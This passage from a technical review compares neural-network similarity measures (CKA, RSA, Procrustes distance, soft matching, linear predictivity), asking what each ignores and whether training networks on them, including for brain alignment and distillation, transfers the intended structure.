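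So CKA is insensitive to small components and sensitive to large ones, whether or not the large ones matter. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a related effect. If a model contains a rotated copy of the target together with strong noise spread over many units, CKA falls to at most the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$, where k is the number of dimensions of the target's activity and P is the number of stimuli (here not the Procrustes distance). With 10 dimensions and 1,000 stimuli, that is about 0.1, even though the model still contains the full copy.

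### Earlier tests against function

Researchers had noticed both the leniency and the severity of these scores before anyone derived the formulas for lost components. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed that a measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore those that don't. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the smallest. They trained a linear classifier (a *probe*) on the layer to measure how much information about a sentence's sentiment was left. Their threshold for a noticeable change was the typical distance between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting weights.

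CKA crossed the threshold only after 97% of the components had been removed, when the probe's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63% (chance was 50%). Procrustes distance crossed it at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%. A weighted form of canonical correlation analysis crossed it first, at about 55%, with accuracy at 75%. But it failed the opposite test, because it placed the seventh layers of two differently initialised copies further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy.

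Ding and colleagues then turned both tests into a benchmark. For many sets of networks, they took the best performer as a reference and correlated each network's distance from it with how much less accurate the network was. When the networks differed in deleted components, the rank correlation was 0.86 for Procrustes distance and 0.75 for CKA. When the representations came from different depths, CKA was slightly ahead (0.88 against 0.86 on one probe, 0.91 against 0.89 on another). Averaged over all the language tests, the two were close, at 0.58 and 0.56. On the hardest tests, where both pretraining and fine-tuning started from different random seeds and accuracy was measured on unfamiliar kinds of sentences, no measure's correlation exceeded 0.25. Procrustes distance was thus better mainly because it was more consistent.

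The survey by Klabunde and colleagues reports later tests with similar results. In one, Procrustes distance and CKA both followed function more closely than measures based on canonical correlation. In another, GULP, a distance between the outputs of ridge decoders, did better than CKA.

Ding and colleagues changed function with little effect on CKA, whereas *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) shows that CKA can fall sharply while function stays the same. It proves that when some of the stimuli's points move in one direction and the others stay put, linear CKA with the original representation approaches a limit as the distance grows. This limit is usually far below 1, and it is tiny if only one point out of tens of thousands moves. The next layer's output stays the same if its weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement.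 In the four-picture example, moving only the animal photograph farther and farther along a new third unit lowers the target's CKA with its original version from 1 toward 0.37, but a readout that gives this unit zero weight produces the same outputs as before.

The same thing happened in an image classifier with nine layers. Davari and colleagues moved the representations of one class of images away from the rest in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries between classes. CKA with the original layer dropped quickly towards zero, while the same linear classifier still sorted the images in both versions with over 90% accuracy. When they moved only a single image, it had to go much farther to cause the drop.

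Their last experiment is the most relevant to training, because it put CKA into the loss. They continued training the trained classifier with two loss terms. One kept its outputs close to the original ones, and the other pulled the CKA between every pair of its layers towards values they chose. Test accuracy was 85.9% for the original network, 85.5% after they raised the similarity between all layers, and 85.4% after they lowered it. They also made the table of similarities resemble drawings of a goblin and a Christmas tree, with accuracy never below 85.3%. In the last hidden layer of the network whose similarities they had raised, part of one class had moved far away from everything else. The loss did not specify this outcome, but it fits the variance formulas, since two layers that push the same few images far out share a dominant component, and that component determines most of their CKA.

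This experiment compared layers of the same network as it trained, so the layers could become similar by developing any shared dominant component. With a fixed target, such as a brain recording, the network has to reproduce the target's own dominant components. CKA can still come close to 1 before the network has captured the rest of the target's structure, and the order in which Cloos and colleagues saw components emerge suggests that this is what usually happens when networks are trained on CKA.

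## Soft matching, which compares networks unit by unit

Linear predictivity, CKA and Procrustes distance all give the rotated model a perfect score, although each of its units mixes two factors that separate units encode in the target. A researcher who cares about what single neurons respond to needs a score that reflects this difference by comparing *tuning curves*. A unit's tuning curve is the list of its responses to every stimulus, which is its column in the representation matrix.

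### One-to-one matching and unequal widths

The simplest score of this kind pairs each target unit with one model unit, choosing the pairs so that the tuning curves lie as close together as possible. If $x_i$ is the i-th column of X and $y_j$ the j-th column of Y, the squared one-to-one matching distance is

$$\min_{\sigma} \sum_i \lVert x_i - y_{\sigma(i)}\rVert^2$$

where σ runs over all orderings of the model's units. No computer could try every ordering of even 100 units, but Khosla and Williams explain why a fast exact solution exists:

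1. Record the pairing in a table P, with $P_{ij} = 1$ if target unit i and model unit j are partners and 0 otherwise. Every row and every column then sums to 1, and the squared distance is $\sum_{ij} P_{ij}\lVert x_i - y_j\rVert^2$.
2. Allow fractions in P, as long as no entry is negative and the rows and columns still sum to 1.
3. The cost is linear in P, so at least one corner of the set of allowed tables reaches the minimum. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, the corners are exactly the tables without fractions. Allowing fractions therefore doesn't lower the minimum, and a linear-programming solver finds the best ordering.

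The method fails when the target has d units and the model has a different number, p. The entries of P would have to total d when summed by rows and p when summed by columns, which is impossible.

One way to match networks of different sizes is to pair each target unit with a different model unit and leave the surplus model units unmatched. Another, called semi-matching, pairs each target unit with its best match, even if several target units share that match. Both methods can ignore some model units, so a wide network tends to look similar to everything. Khosla and Williams illustrate this with two three-unit networks whose units are uncorrelated across networks, and a six-unit network that contains close matches for both. The two small networks score 0 against each other, but each scores 1 against the large one. With soft matching, each small network scores 0.5 against the large one.

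### Soft matching as a transport problem

Soft matching keeps the fractions and changes the sums:

$$d^2(X,Y) = \min_P \sum_{ij} P_{ij}\lVert x_i - y_j\rVert^2, \qquad P_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{d},\quad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{p}$$

Khosla and Williams describe soft matching as a shipping problem between warehouses. Each of the d target units must ship out exactly 1/d of the goods, and each of the p model units must receive exactly 1/p. A target unit may split its goods among several model units. The best plan minimizes the sum, over all shipments, of the amount moved times the squared distance between the two units' tuning curves. The network simplex algorithm finds this plan in time that grows as $n^3 \log n$ for two systems of n units, so doubling both widths multiplies the running time by a little more than eight.

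Soft matching distance is the square root of the minimum cost, which optimal transport theory calls the 2-Wasserstein distance between two clouds of points. Here each point is a unit, in a space with one axis per stimulus. The distance is therefore symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. When d = p, it equals the one-to-one matching distance divided by $\sqrt d$.

A Wasserstein distance is zero only when the two clouds coincide, which means that every tuning curve makes up the same share of the units in both systems. Reordering the model's units doesn't change these shares, and neither does repeating every unit the same number of times, but repeating some units more than others does. If the target has units $3u$ and $v$ and the model has units $3u$, $3u$ and $v$, then $v$ makes up half of the target but only a third of the model. The remaining sixth of the target's weight must move from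 $v$ to $3u$. The squared distance is 40/6, or about 6.7, compared with an average variance of 20 per target unit.

If the target's units all differ, a perfect score therefore requires p to be a multiple of d. No three-unit model can match the two-unit target exactly. The best one has units $3u$, $(3u+v)/2$ and $v$, and a squared distance of 3.3 from the target. The restriction hardly matters for very wide layers. If the target has 100 neurons, a layer of 2,048 units can hold 20 copies of each, and only 48 units have to be blends.

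Training can also produce blends. If the best plan P is unique, the gradient of the squared distance is the same as if P were fixed. Gradient descent then moves each model unit towards the average of its partners in the target, weighted by the amounts that P assigns to them.

Surplus units lower the soft matching score but not linear predictivity. Suppose a layer of 1,000 units contains an exact copy of 100 target neurons and 900 units uncorrelated with any of them. Given enough stimuli, linear predictivity is perfect, but the average correlation under the best soft matching is only 0.1, because each copy can carry at most a thousandth of the total weight. The low score is reasonable if the 100 neurons are the whole system. If they are a small sample from a cortical area, the other 900 units may correspond to neurons that nobody recorded, and the low score would reflect the limited recording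 as much as the network.

The picture detector shows the benefit of counting every unit. Adding it to the model that lost B raises linear predictivity, averaged over units, from 0.50 to 1, but raises the average correlation under soft matching only from 0.50 to 0.53. Semi-matching gives 0.79, because it can match the unit $v$ to the detector and leave out the useless unit $w$.

### Two forms that rank models differently

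Soft matching comes in two forms. The *inner-product form* follows from the distance, once we divide out the overall size of each representation:

$$s(X,Y) = \frac{\sqrt{dp}\,\sum_{ij} P_{ij}\, x_i^\top y_j}{\lVert X\rVert\,\lVert Y\rVert}$$

The *correlation form* scales every centred unit to length 1 before matching, so $x_i^\top y_j$ becomes the correlation between two units and the score is the average correlation between partners.

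In the four-picture example, the rotated model's first unit has an inner product of 25.5 with $3u$, and its second unit has an inner product of 2.8 with $v$. These sum to 28.3, and dividing by 40 gives 0.71. The corresponding correlations are 0.95 and 0.32, which average 0.63. The table also includes the target turned by 90 degrees, whose units are $-v$ and $3u$.

| Model | Inner-product form | Correlation form | NBS |
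|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Rotated by 90 degrees | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| Reweighted | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Lost B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The 90-degree turn only swaps the two units and reverses the sign of one. In the correlation form, $3u$ matches perfectly (correlation 1) and $v$ is paired with its exact opposite (correlation −1), so the two cancel out. In the inner-product form, $3u$ outweighs $v$ because it is larger.

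The inner-product form never exceeds NBS, so a high score guarantees a high NBS. When the widths are equal, every reordering of units is also a rotation, so the best rotation does at least as well as the best reordering. When the widths are unequal, the same bound holds because multiplying by the table $\sqrt{dp}\,P$ never lengthens a vector.

But the inner-product form also weights by variance, so it gives the model that lost B a score of 0.90, the same score NBS gives. Ignoring fewer transformations doesn't make a score more sensitive to weak signals. In the earlier example of one strong component and a hundred weak ones, now with one unit per component, a model that replaces all the weak ones with noise again scores 0.5.

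The correlation form gives that model about 0.01, because every unit counts equally. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish the reweighted model from the target, although NBS and CKA can. Counting units equally helps only when the weak signal has its own units. Suppose the target were the rotated representation, with units $(3u-v)/\sqrt2$ and $(3u+v)/\sqrt2$, and a model replaced $v$ with $w$ in both. Each unit would correlate at 0.90 with its partner, so the correlation form would give the model 0.90 even though it has lost B completely. Many neurons respond to several variables at once, and for recordings of such neurons the correlation form may miss a lost factor as easily as the inner-product form does.

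Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) combine the two forms in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*. They fit the plan to squared distances on part of the stimuli and report the mean correlation between units on the rest. The combined score can differ from either form. If we turn the target by 60 degrees, squared distances favour pairing $3u$ with the second unit, because that pair has the largest inner product. The mean correlation under this pairing is 0.24, whereas the correlation form pairs the units the other way and gets 0.53. In their experiments, the combined score separated families of vision models almost as well as RSA and CKA did.

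### What a ReLU layer leaves free

Matching single units makes sense only if the units' own axes are special. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) considers a simple case where they are not: a two-layer network without nonlinear functions, whose second layer can undo any invertible linear map of the first layer's output. Khosla and Williams suggest that nonlinear functions such as ReLU make the axes special.

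We can work out exactly which changes survive a ReLU. Let z be the row of summed inputs to a layer's units, and suppose we change the incoming weights so that z becomes zA, with A invertible. The next layer can compensate if there is a matrix B with

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(zA) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\,B \quad \text{for every } z$$

Two choices of z settle what A can be:

1. Let only unit i receive input. If the input is −1, the right side is zero, so the i-th row of A has no negative entries. If the input is 1, the equation says that the i-th rows of A and B are equal. Hence B = A.
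2. Let unit i receive 1 and another unit k receive −t. The right side is the i-th row of A, whatever t is. On the left, a large t wipes out every entry of that row where the k-th row is positive. Those entries must therefore have been zero already.

Each column of A can then contain at most one positive entry, and since A is invertible, it has exactly one positive entry in each row and column. The next layer can undo a change for every input only if the change reorders the units, multiplies each unit by its own positive factor, or does both. It cannot undo a 45-degree rotation for every input.

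At equal widths, these are also the transformations that the correlation form ignores. By this standard, the inner-product form is too strict, because it penalises differences in unit scale even when the outgoing weights compensate exactly. CKA and Procrustes distance also penalise these differences, and they ignore rotations that a ReLU layer cannot undo. However, the proof concerns changes to the weights of a given network, and two networks can compute the same function in other ways, such as with different intermediate features.

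The proof also doesn't establish what the units will respond to. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term *privileged basis* for a layer that encourages features to align with individual units, but warns that features often don't align with units even in such a layer. Whether they do, and whether two networks settle on the same axes, are empirical questions.

### Whether separately trained systems share axes

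Khosla and Williams tested this by taking the same layer from two image classifiers and computing the correlation form of soft matching. They then gradually rotated one layer's activity towards a random orientation, recomputing the score at each stage. The score fell steadily in both early and late layers. It did so for two copies of ResNet20 with different starting weights, for ResNet20 against a different architecture (VGG16), and for networks trained on different image sets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Rotation keeps all distances, so the score would have stayed about the same if the original axes were arbitrary. The effect is visible in the first layer of AlexNet, where many of the 64 filters detect edges. After a random rotation of the filters, hardly any trace of edge detectors remains.

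Brains seem to share axes too. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) compares recordings from several brain systems with one another and with convolutional networks trained on natural images or sounds. The axes agreed between individuals, between networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. The paper also reports that the shared axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages than other axes would.

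The evidence from language models is weaker. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) applied the rotation test to the residual streams of 12 models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. The residual stream is the running total that each block of a transformer reads from and adds to. No nonlinear function acts on its units separately, so the ReLU argument gives no reason to expect special axes there.

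Their score is a form of semi-matching. It pairs each target unit with the model unit that has the highest absolute correlation with it on some of the stimuli, then averages the correlations of these pairs on the remaining stimuli. Semi-matching favours wide models, but rotation doesn't change a model's width, so the comparison between original and rotated axes is fair. The targets were other language models and brain scans of people reading the same 627 sentences. The scans came from two experiments, and their target units were single voxels (small blocks of tissue) in areas that respond to language.

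| Target | Original axes | Random rotation | Original axes better in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Brain scans, 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 | 12 of 12 models |
| Brain scans, 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 | 12 of 12 models |

The advantage of the original axes is consistent but small. Between language models, randomly rotated axes reach more than 90% of the original score, so shared geometry accounts for most of the agreement between single units. Two copies of one model with different starting weights agreed better than any other pair (0.30), but rotation lowered their score about as much as it lowered the others. The relative loss was larger for the brain data, at 17% and 27%, but the original scores were very low. Each voxel also averages over many neurons, so the brain results concern the tuning of patches of tissue, not single cells.

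De Varda and colleagues also used as targets linguistic features such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. The original axes had higher correlations with all five kinds of feature, by 0.018 to 0.054, though only 9 of the 12 models showed the advantage for emotion ratings.

De Varda and colleagues then searched for the rotation that made single units match each target best. On held-out stimuli, the rotated axes matched better than the original ones for every model and every target, mostly by a wide margin. A single rotation fitted to all 16 feature tasks together did about as well as separate ones, so the gap doesn't come from tailoring the axes to each feature. They call the axes of language models "partially canonical". They note that the original axes come much closer to the best rotation in sensory cortex and convolutional networks, and suspect that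 language requires the same units to carry many kinds of information at once.

The axes also affect how later stages can read the activity. When de Varda and colleagues trained ridge readouts for the linguistic features, the weights were concentrated on fewer units in the original axes than after a random rotation. Rotation-invariant scores cannot reflect this advantage, which matters if connections use scarce resources, as they do in a brain.

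Most of the alignment comes from training. In pairs of models that differed only in their random seed, at five sizes, the advantage of the original axes averaged 0.003 before training, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 after 143,000 steps. Most of the increase came after step 30,000. Yamins and Nayebi attribute shared axes to the constraints of a hard task, but their result for single units requires a nonlinear function on each unit. For the residual stream, de Varda and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the Adam optimiser causes the alignment because it scales each weight's update separately, which treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions.

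Shared axes might also help a network do its task. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 small image classifiers with soft matching in the loss. Networks trained to match a reference network's axes were more accurate than those trained to avoid them. Because both groups had an alignment term, the difference could arise because avoiding good axes lowers accuracy, and not because matching them raises it.

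## Whether a permissive training target can be met without shared structure

The table below collects the results from earlier sections for the three models of the four-picture example under all five scores. It uses one version of each score: R² pooled over units for linear predictivity, Pearson correlation of squared Euclidean distances for RSA, linear CKA, NBS for Procrustes distance, and the correlation form of soft matching. The best value is 1 in every row.

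| Score | Rotated model | Reweighted model | Model that lost B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear predictivity | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| RSA | 1 | −0.32 | 0.98 |
| CKA | 1 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| Procrustes (NBS) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Soft matching | 0.63 | 1 | 0.50 |

Every score is perfect for at least one model that isn't a copy of the target. A network trained on any of them could therefore reach the maximum and still differ from the target in some way. The worry about permissive targets is that the difference will be one the researcher cares about, and it rests on three premises:

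1. A score with a larger invariance class has a larger solution set.
2. The score does not favour one member of its solution set over another, so training settles wherever the task loss, the regularisation and the starting weights lead.
3. What the score leaves free may include the structure the researcher wanted.

If all three are true, a network can get a perfect score without sharing that structure with the target.

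### Perfect scores and high scores

A more permissive training target has more solutions almost by definition, because ignoring additional transformations can add solutions but never remove them. The added solutions make no practical difference if the network's architecture cannot produce them.

Training usually stops short of a perfect score, though, and Cloos and colleagues' results show how much CKA can miss there. At a threshold of 0.95, the model that lost B passes on CKA but fails on linear predictivity. Linear predictivity is then the safer target for keeping both factors linearly readable, although CKA is the stricter score. The premise is sound for perfect scores, but it doesn't establish which of two scores will be easier to game at 0.95.

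### Whether a hard task removes the freedom

An invariant score has no gradient along the transformations it ignores, so something else must determine which of the perfectly scoring networks training reaches. In most training runs, the task loss does much to determine this. Yamins and Nayebi argue that a sufficiently hard task leaves almost no room for these networks to differ. They formalise the *contravariance principle*, which Cao and Yamins had put forward informally. Under this principle, the harder a task is, the fewer networks of a given size solve it, and the more alike those networks must be.

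Two networks, A and B, are *weakly aligned* at a layer if a one-to-one affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns the summed inputs to A's units, before the nonlinear function, into those of B for every input in the task. They are *strongly aligned* if each unit of A has its own partner in B whose summed input is the same up to a constant factor.

Their first theorem concerns *used* units. A ReLU unit is used if the task's inputs push its summed input to both sides of zero and the next layer gives its output some weight. If A and B are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, every used unit of A in the earlier layer has a partner in B. For ReLU networks, the proof looks for the places where the function from one layer to the next bends:

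1. Let $z$ be A's summed inputs at the earlier layer. A's next layer receives a weighted sum of the terms ReLU($z_j$). As a function of $z$, this sum bends wherever a used unit's $z_j$ crosses zero and is straight elsewhere.
2. Because the networks are weakly aligned at the earlier layer, each of B's summed inputs there is an affine function of $z$. B's next layer therefore bends where one of these affine functions crosses zero.
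3. Because they are also weakly aligned at the next layer, a one-to-one affine map connects the two next layers. Such a map can neither create a bend nor remove one, so the bends must be in the same places.
4. Two affine functions that are zero on the same plane are multiples of each other. Each used $z_j$ is therefore a multiple of one of B's summed inputs.

The four-picture example shows what goes wrong when the axes differ. Suppose the columns of the target and the rotated model are summed inputs to a ReLU layer, with no constants added. After the ReLU, the target's first unit responds to the two animals and its second to the two photographs. The rotated model's units are $(3u-v)/\sqrt2$ and $(3u+v)/\sqrt2$, and both are negative for both tools. After the ReLU, the rotated model therefore outputs zero for both the tool photograph and the tool drawing, so no later layer can distinguish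 them, whereas the target's next layer can. The two representations matched perfectly under linear predictivity, RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance before the ReLU, but afterward they don't match even under a linear map. Adding constants could repair the rotated model on these four pictures, but not in general on a task whose inputs fill the region around each unit's threshold, where the ReLU bends.

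The guarantee covers only the units that a layer must use for the task. Yamins and Nayebi write $m$ for the smallest number of units that any network of the given architecture can use and still solve the task to a given loss. In a layer of $d$ units, at least a fraction $m/d$ have partners. If a task needs 600 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 60% of the layer's units must have partners.

Weak alignment at two adjacent layers is a strong assumption, so another theorem starts from agreement at the last layer alone. Each summed input to the last layer is a weighted sum of nonlinear functions, one for each unit in the previous layer. If two networks agree at the last layer, they express the same function as two such sums. If the previous layer is *minimal*, meaning its units are distinct enough to be told apart by their contributions, the terms of the two sums must match one by one, and so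 must the units. The same argument then applies one layer further back. Yamins and Nayebi call this backward spread of agreement *zippering*.

Two sums can also be equal when their terms are different, and this would stop the zippering. For example, a block of layers that together compute the identity could sit at different depths in two networks without changing their outputs. Yamins and Nayebi prove that minimality either excludes these exceptions or confines them to a set of weights with zero volume, so weights drawn at random from a smooth distribution would almost never fall in it.

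If these conditions hold, the premise about where training settles is still true but harmless, because the task leads every network to the same units, up to order and scale, whichever score the researcher adds. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the search for the right metric is "a bit moot".

### How far real networks meet the conditions

Weak alignment is a stronger condition than high linear predictivity. Because the affine map is one-to-one, A's activity must determine B's and B's must determine A's. A layer that contains an exact copy of the target along with a thousand unrelated units predicts the target perfectly but isn't weakly aligned with it. High forward linear predictivity, the usual training target, therefore doesn't guarantee the weak alignment that the theorem assumes. Weak alignment is harder to establish with brain recordings, which sample a few hundred neurons from an area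 and measure firing after the nonlinearity. Thobani and colleagues found that even copies of one network match less well after the nonlinearity than before it.

Real networks also agree only approximately. Yamins and Nayebi extend both theorems to this case, but the guarantees contain constants they don't calculate. For two adjacent layers, they prove by contradiction that a constant exists. If misaligned units persisted while the linear errors shrank to zero, some limiting pair of networks would be weakly aligned without matching units, which the exact theorem rules out. The proof shows that the units eventually match as the errors shrink, but not how small the errors have to be.

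For zippering, the fraction of units in layer $r$ that match with accuracy at least θ satisfies

$$\text{fraction matched} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{e^2\,\prod_\ell L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2\, d_r}$$

where $e$ is the error at the last layer, $d_r$ is the number of units in layer $r$, and $L_\ell$ limits how much an error can grow in going back through layer $\ell$. Suppose that errors can double at each of five layers, so that the product is 1,024. In a layer of 1,000 units with θ = 0.9, the formula guarantees that half the units match only if $e^2$ is below about 0.005. If the last layer also has 1,000 units, each with a variance of 1, that is about five millionths of its variance. The networks may match much better than the guarantee requires, but the guarantee alone says little about two image classifiers that disagree on many photographs.

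What fraction of a layer's units a task requires is an open question. Yamins and Nayebi expect it to be moderate or high in networks trained on broad tasks. They point out that image networks have layers of modest width for the variety of images they must classify, and that language models keep improving as they get larger, which suggests that the added capacity is used. These arguments only make the expectation plausible, and they say that an estimate would need experiments such as pruning units or retraining with narrower layers. They also cite recurrent networks in which harder tasks made the learned dynamics more similar across random seeds while the weights became more different, as contravariance predicts.

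Some evidence points the other way. Davari and colleagues reshaped an image classifier's CKA at will while its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so its task clearly left it considerable freedom. Training could also lead weights into the zero-volume set of exceptions, since trained weights are far from uniformly distributed. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason to expect this, but leave the question for future work.

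In transformers, the matching of single units applies to the blocks' nonlinear layers, and a related result holds for attention, but only linear agreement extends to the residual stream. This fits the small advantage that de Varda and colleagues measured for the stream's original axes.

Even where the theorems apply, they don't determine everything that RSA and CKA measure. Strong alignment allows each unit to be scaled by a constant and ignores how many copies of a unit a network contains. If a model repeats the target's unit $v$ nine times and keeps one copy of $3u$, every unit still has an exact partner and linear predictivity is perfect, but CKA falls to 0.78. With 81 copies of $v$, it falls to 0.22, the same as for the reweighted model. Yamins and Nayebi regard such differences as irrelevant to the task and suggest removing them before comparing distance tables.

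Yamins and Nayebi predict that, among networks that perform a hard task well, ridge regression should track behaviour better than RSA or CKA. The existing evidence points the other way. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) found that Procrustes distance and linear CKA separated trained from untrained networks and agreed with behavioural measures, while linear predictivity agreed with behaviour only moderately. Yamins and Nayebi reply that many of the networks in that comparison had random filters and performed poorly, so their theory doesn't cover them. This is reasonable, but nobody has yet run the comparison only on networks that perform well.

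The theory also implies that a similarity score is of little use in training. If the task alone forces two networks to share their units, adding a similarity term to the loss cannot change the solution, though it might speed up learning. Researchers add the term because they expect the task to allow more than one solution, and in that case the choice of score affects which of those solutions training can reach.

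### When the freedom does no harm

Differences among the representations that meet the target are harmless if whatever reads the representation can undo them without loss. A linear readout can undo a rotation, but a layer that applies a ReLU to each unit cannot. Training on the same score can therefore be safe at the last layer of a classifier and unsafe in the middle of the network.

The freedom also does no harm if the task loss protects the structure in question. For example, a task that required a linear readout of the medium would protect B. The risk is to structure that neither the task nor the score tests, and researchers often want that kind of structure from a brain, such as robustness to images unlike those in training.

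*Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compared the image network ResNet-50 with a version trained to resist adversarial attacks. Linear maps from the two networks predicted the responses of IT neurons to natural images with nearly identical R². For each recording site, the researchers then synthesised images that each model predicted would drive the site's activity up or down by set amounts. The two models differed greatly in how well they controlled the neurons. Either network would have been suitable for predicting responses to natural images, but their R² scores did not show this difference in control.

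A second example comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through scalp electrodes. Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, studied people who imagined moving their hands, feet or tongue. They summarised each trial by the variances and covariances of eight electrodes and measured the distances between trials with a formula whose result is unchanged by any invertible linear remixing of the electrodes. They then remixed each person's electrodes so that everyone's average trial coincided. A classifier that had identified the person from a single trial with 96% accuracy dropped to chance, while the distances between imagined movements changed only by rounding error. In a public dataset of nine people with four imagined movements, the same remixing raised a simple decoder's accuracy on new people from 32% to 45%, where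 chance was 25%. A score built on those distances would not reflect the remixing, even though it mattered a great deal to a decoder shared between people.

Goodhart's law bears on whether the leftover freedom makes training merely wasteful or damaging. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat a measure as the true goal plus a random discrepancy, and work out how the measure correlates with the goal among the candidates that score highest on the measure. They call the law *weak* when pushing the measure further is useless and *strong* when it is harmful. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the correlation shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the correlation becomes negative.

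Similarity scores probably belong nearer the weak form. A score cannot exceed 1, so the discrepancy cannot grow without limit, and once a network is in the solution set, training on the score no longer changes it. The weight λ can still cause harm if the score competes with the task, as when Federer and colleagues lost accuracy at larger weights. The comparison is loose, because El-Mhamdi and Hoang model selection from a pool of candidates instead of gradient descent. In most of their cases the discrepancy is also independent of the goal, whereas a similarity score's errors may well depend on the structure it misses.

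### What training on a score changed

The strongest evidence that a permissive target can transfer useful structure comes from Dapello and colleagues, who used a loss based on CKA to train networks to resemble macaque IT cortex while preserving object recognition accuracy. As the networks became more similar to IT, they became more robust and their behaviour became more human-like. The team measured this similarity on animals held out of training, using two image sets with different statistics.

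The test on other animals matters because a network could have raised its score by fitting the noise or the peculiarities of the animals it was trained on. The gains also held for images with different statistics. They didn't extend to new object categories, which fits the premise that training leaves unconstrained anything the probe set doesn't cover. It is unclear which part of the target produced the gains, since scrambled targets had also helped in the studies by Federer and colleagues and by Li and colleagues.

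*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional networks* also reports that neural guidance during training improves resistance to adversarial attacks. However, robustness is weak evidence of shared structure. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reviews studies in which robust models still made different errors from humans, and others suggesting that robust networks may not use human-like features unless researchers explicitly align them.

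*Monkey upload* aligns networks with several stages of the macaque visual system, partly because responses in V1, the usual target in earlier work, are very noisy. Constraining several stages comes closer to the conditions of contravariance theory than constraining one. But many processing steps separate cortical areas, so they are not adjacent layers in the theory's sense.

Notaro and colleagues had less success when they tested whether a CKA loss generalises. They trained a network to classify five imagined movements from the EEG of 19 people, and added λ(1 − CKA) to the loss to make different people's representations more alike, rather than to match a network to a brain. They left out each person in turn, and repeated this with three random seeds and four values of λ. They measured agreement on held-out data as the average Spearman correlation between two people's tables of distances between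 movements. The *noise ceiling* here is the correlation of each person's table with the average of everyone else's, which checks how reliable the tables are.

| λ | Accuracy (chance 0.20) | Held-out agreement (RSA), mean ± standard deviation over seeds | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.248 | 0.153 ± 0.085 | 0.326 |
| 1 | 0.239 | 0.170 ± 0.076 | 0.347 |
| 10 | 0.234 | 0.118 ± 0.035 | 0.256 |
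| 30 | 0.236 | 0.135 ± 0.023 | 0.252 |

CKA within the training batches rose, but held-out agreement fell from 0.153 without the CKA term to 0.135 at the largest weight. This fall is smaller than the spread between seeds, and agreement was highest at λ = 1, so the data support a lack of improvement but not a decline. The gap between agreement and the ceiling narrowed from 0.173 to 0.116, but only because the ceiling fell further than agreement did.

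The experiment is weaker evidence about gaming than it first seems. CKA within batches rose by only about 0.04, to roughly 0.54, and raising λ thirtyfold made no further difference. Because the network never reached a high score, the experiment could not show whether a high score would have reflected shared structure. It does show that a gain on the training batches, even a small one, need not appear on new people. The held-out measure is also noisy, because five movements give only ten distances per person.

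### How a learned map can absorb the loss

CKA has no map to fit. Many training methods do include one, especially *distillation*, the usual name for training a student network on a teacher. The student's layer is often narrower than the teacher's, so a *projector*, a small trainable map, converts the student's activity Y into the teacher's format before the comparison. The loss is then

$$\lVert YB - X\rVert^2$$

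with B trained alongside the student. After training, the researcher throws the projector away. If B can be any matrix, minimising this loss is the same as maximising linear predictivity. If B must be a rotation, it is the same as minimising Procrustes distance.

The student learns only from the part of the error that reaches it through the projector, and its gradient is $2(YB-X)B^\top$. The table gives the direction in which gradient descent moves two of the four-picture models if B is always the best map for the current student.

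| Model | Best unrestricted linear map | Best rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted, units $u$ and $3v$ | no change | $4u$ and $-4v$ |
| Lost B, units $3u$ and $w$ | no change | $0$ and $2v-2w$ |

For the reweighted model, the unrestricted projector multiplies the first unit by 3 and divides the second by 3. The loss is then zero, so training does not change the student. A rotation cannot rescale the units this way, so training makes the student's first unit grow and its second shrink towards the target.

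The model that lost B is more troubling because its loss isn't zero. The best linear map gives $w$ a weight of zero, since $w$ is useless for predicting $v$, so no error reaches that unit through the projector. The student keeps missing a factor until a small amount of $v$ enters its activity by another route. If the projector must be a rotation, each student unit's projector weights have a fixed total size, so error still reaches the second unit and moves it from $w$ towards $v$.

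In practice the projector and the student train together, and how much each one changes depends on their relative learning speeds. Suppose the student has a single unit $au$, the target is $3u$, and the projector has a weight $b$, with $a = b = 1$ at the start. The loss is zero whenever $ab = 3$. If both learn at the same speed, in small steps, both end at $\sqrt3$, or about 1.73. If the projector learns ten times as fast, $a^2 - b^2/10$ keeps its initial value of 0.9, and training ends with $a = 1.22$ and $b = 2.45$. The student has moved about a ninth of the way from 1 to 3, and the projector that made up the difference is discarded after training. Fixing $b$ at 1 would force the student all the way to 3.

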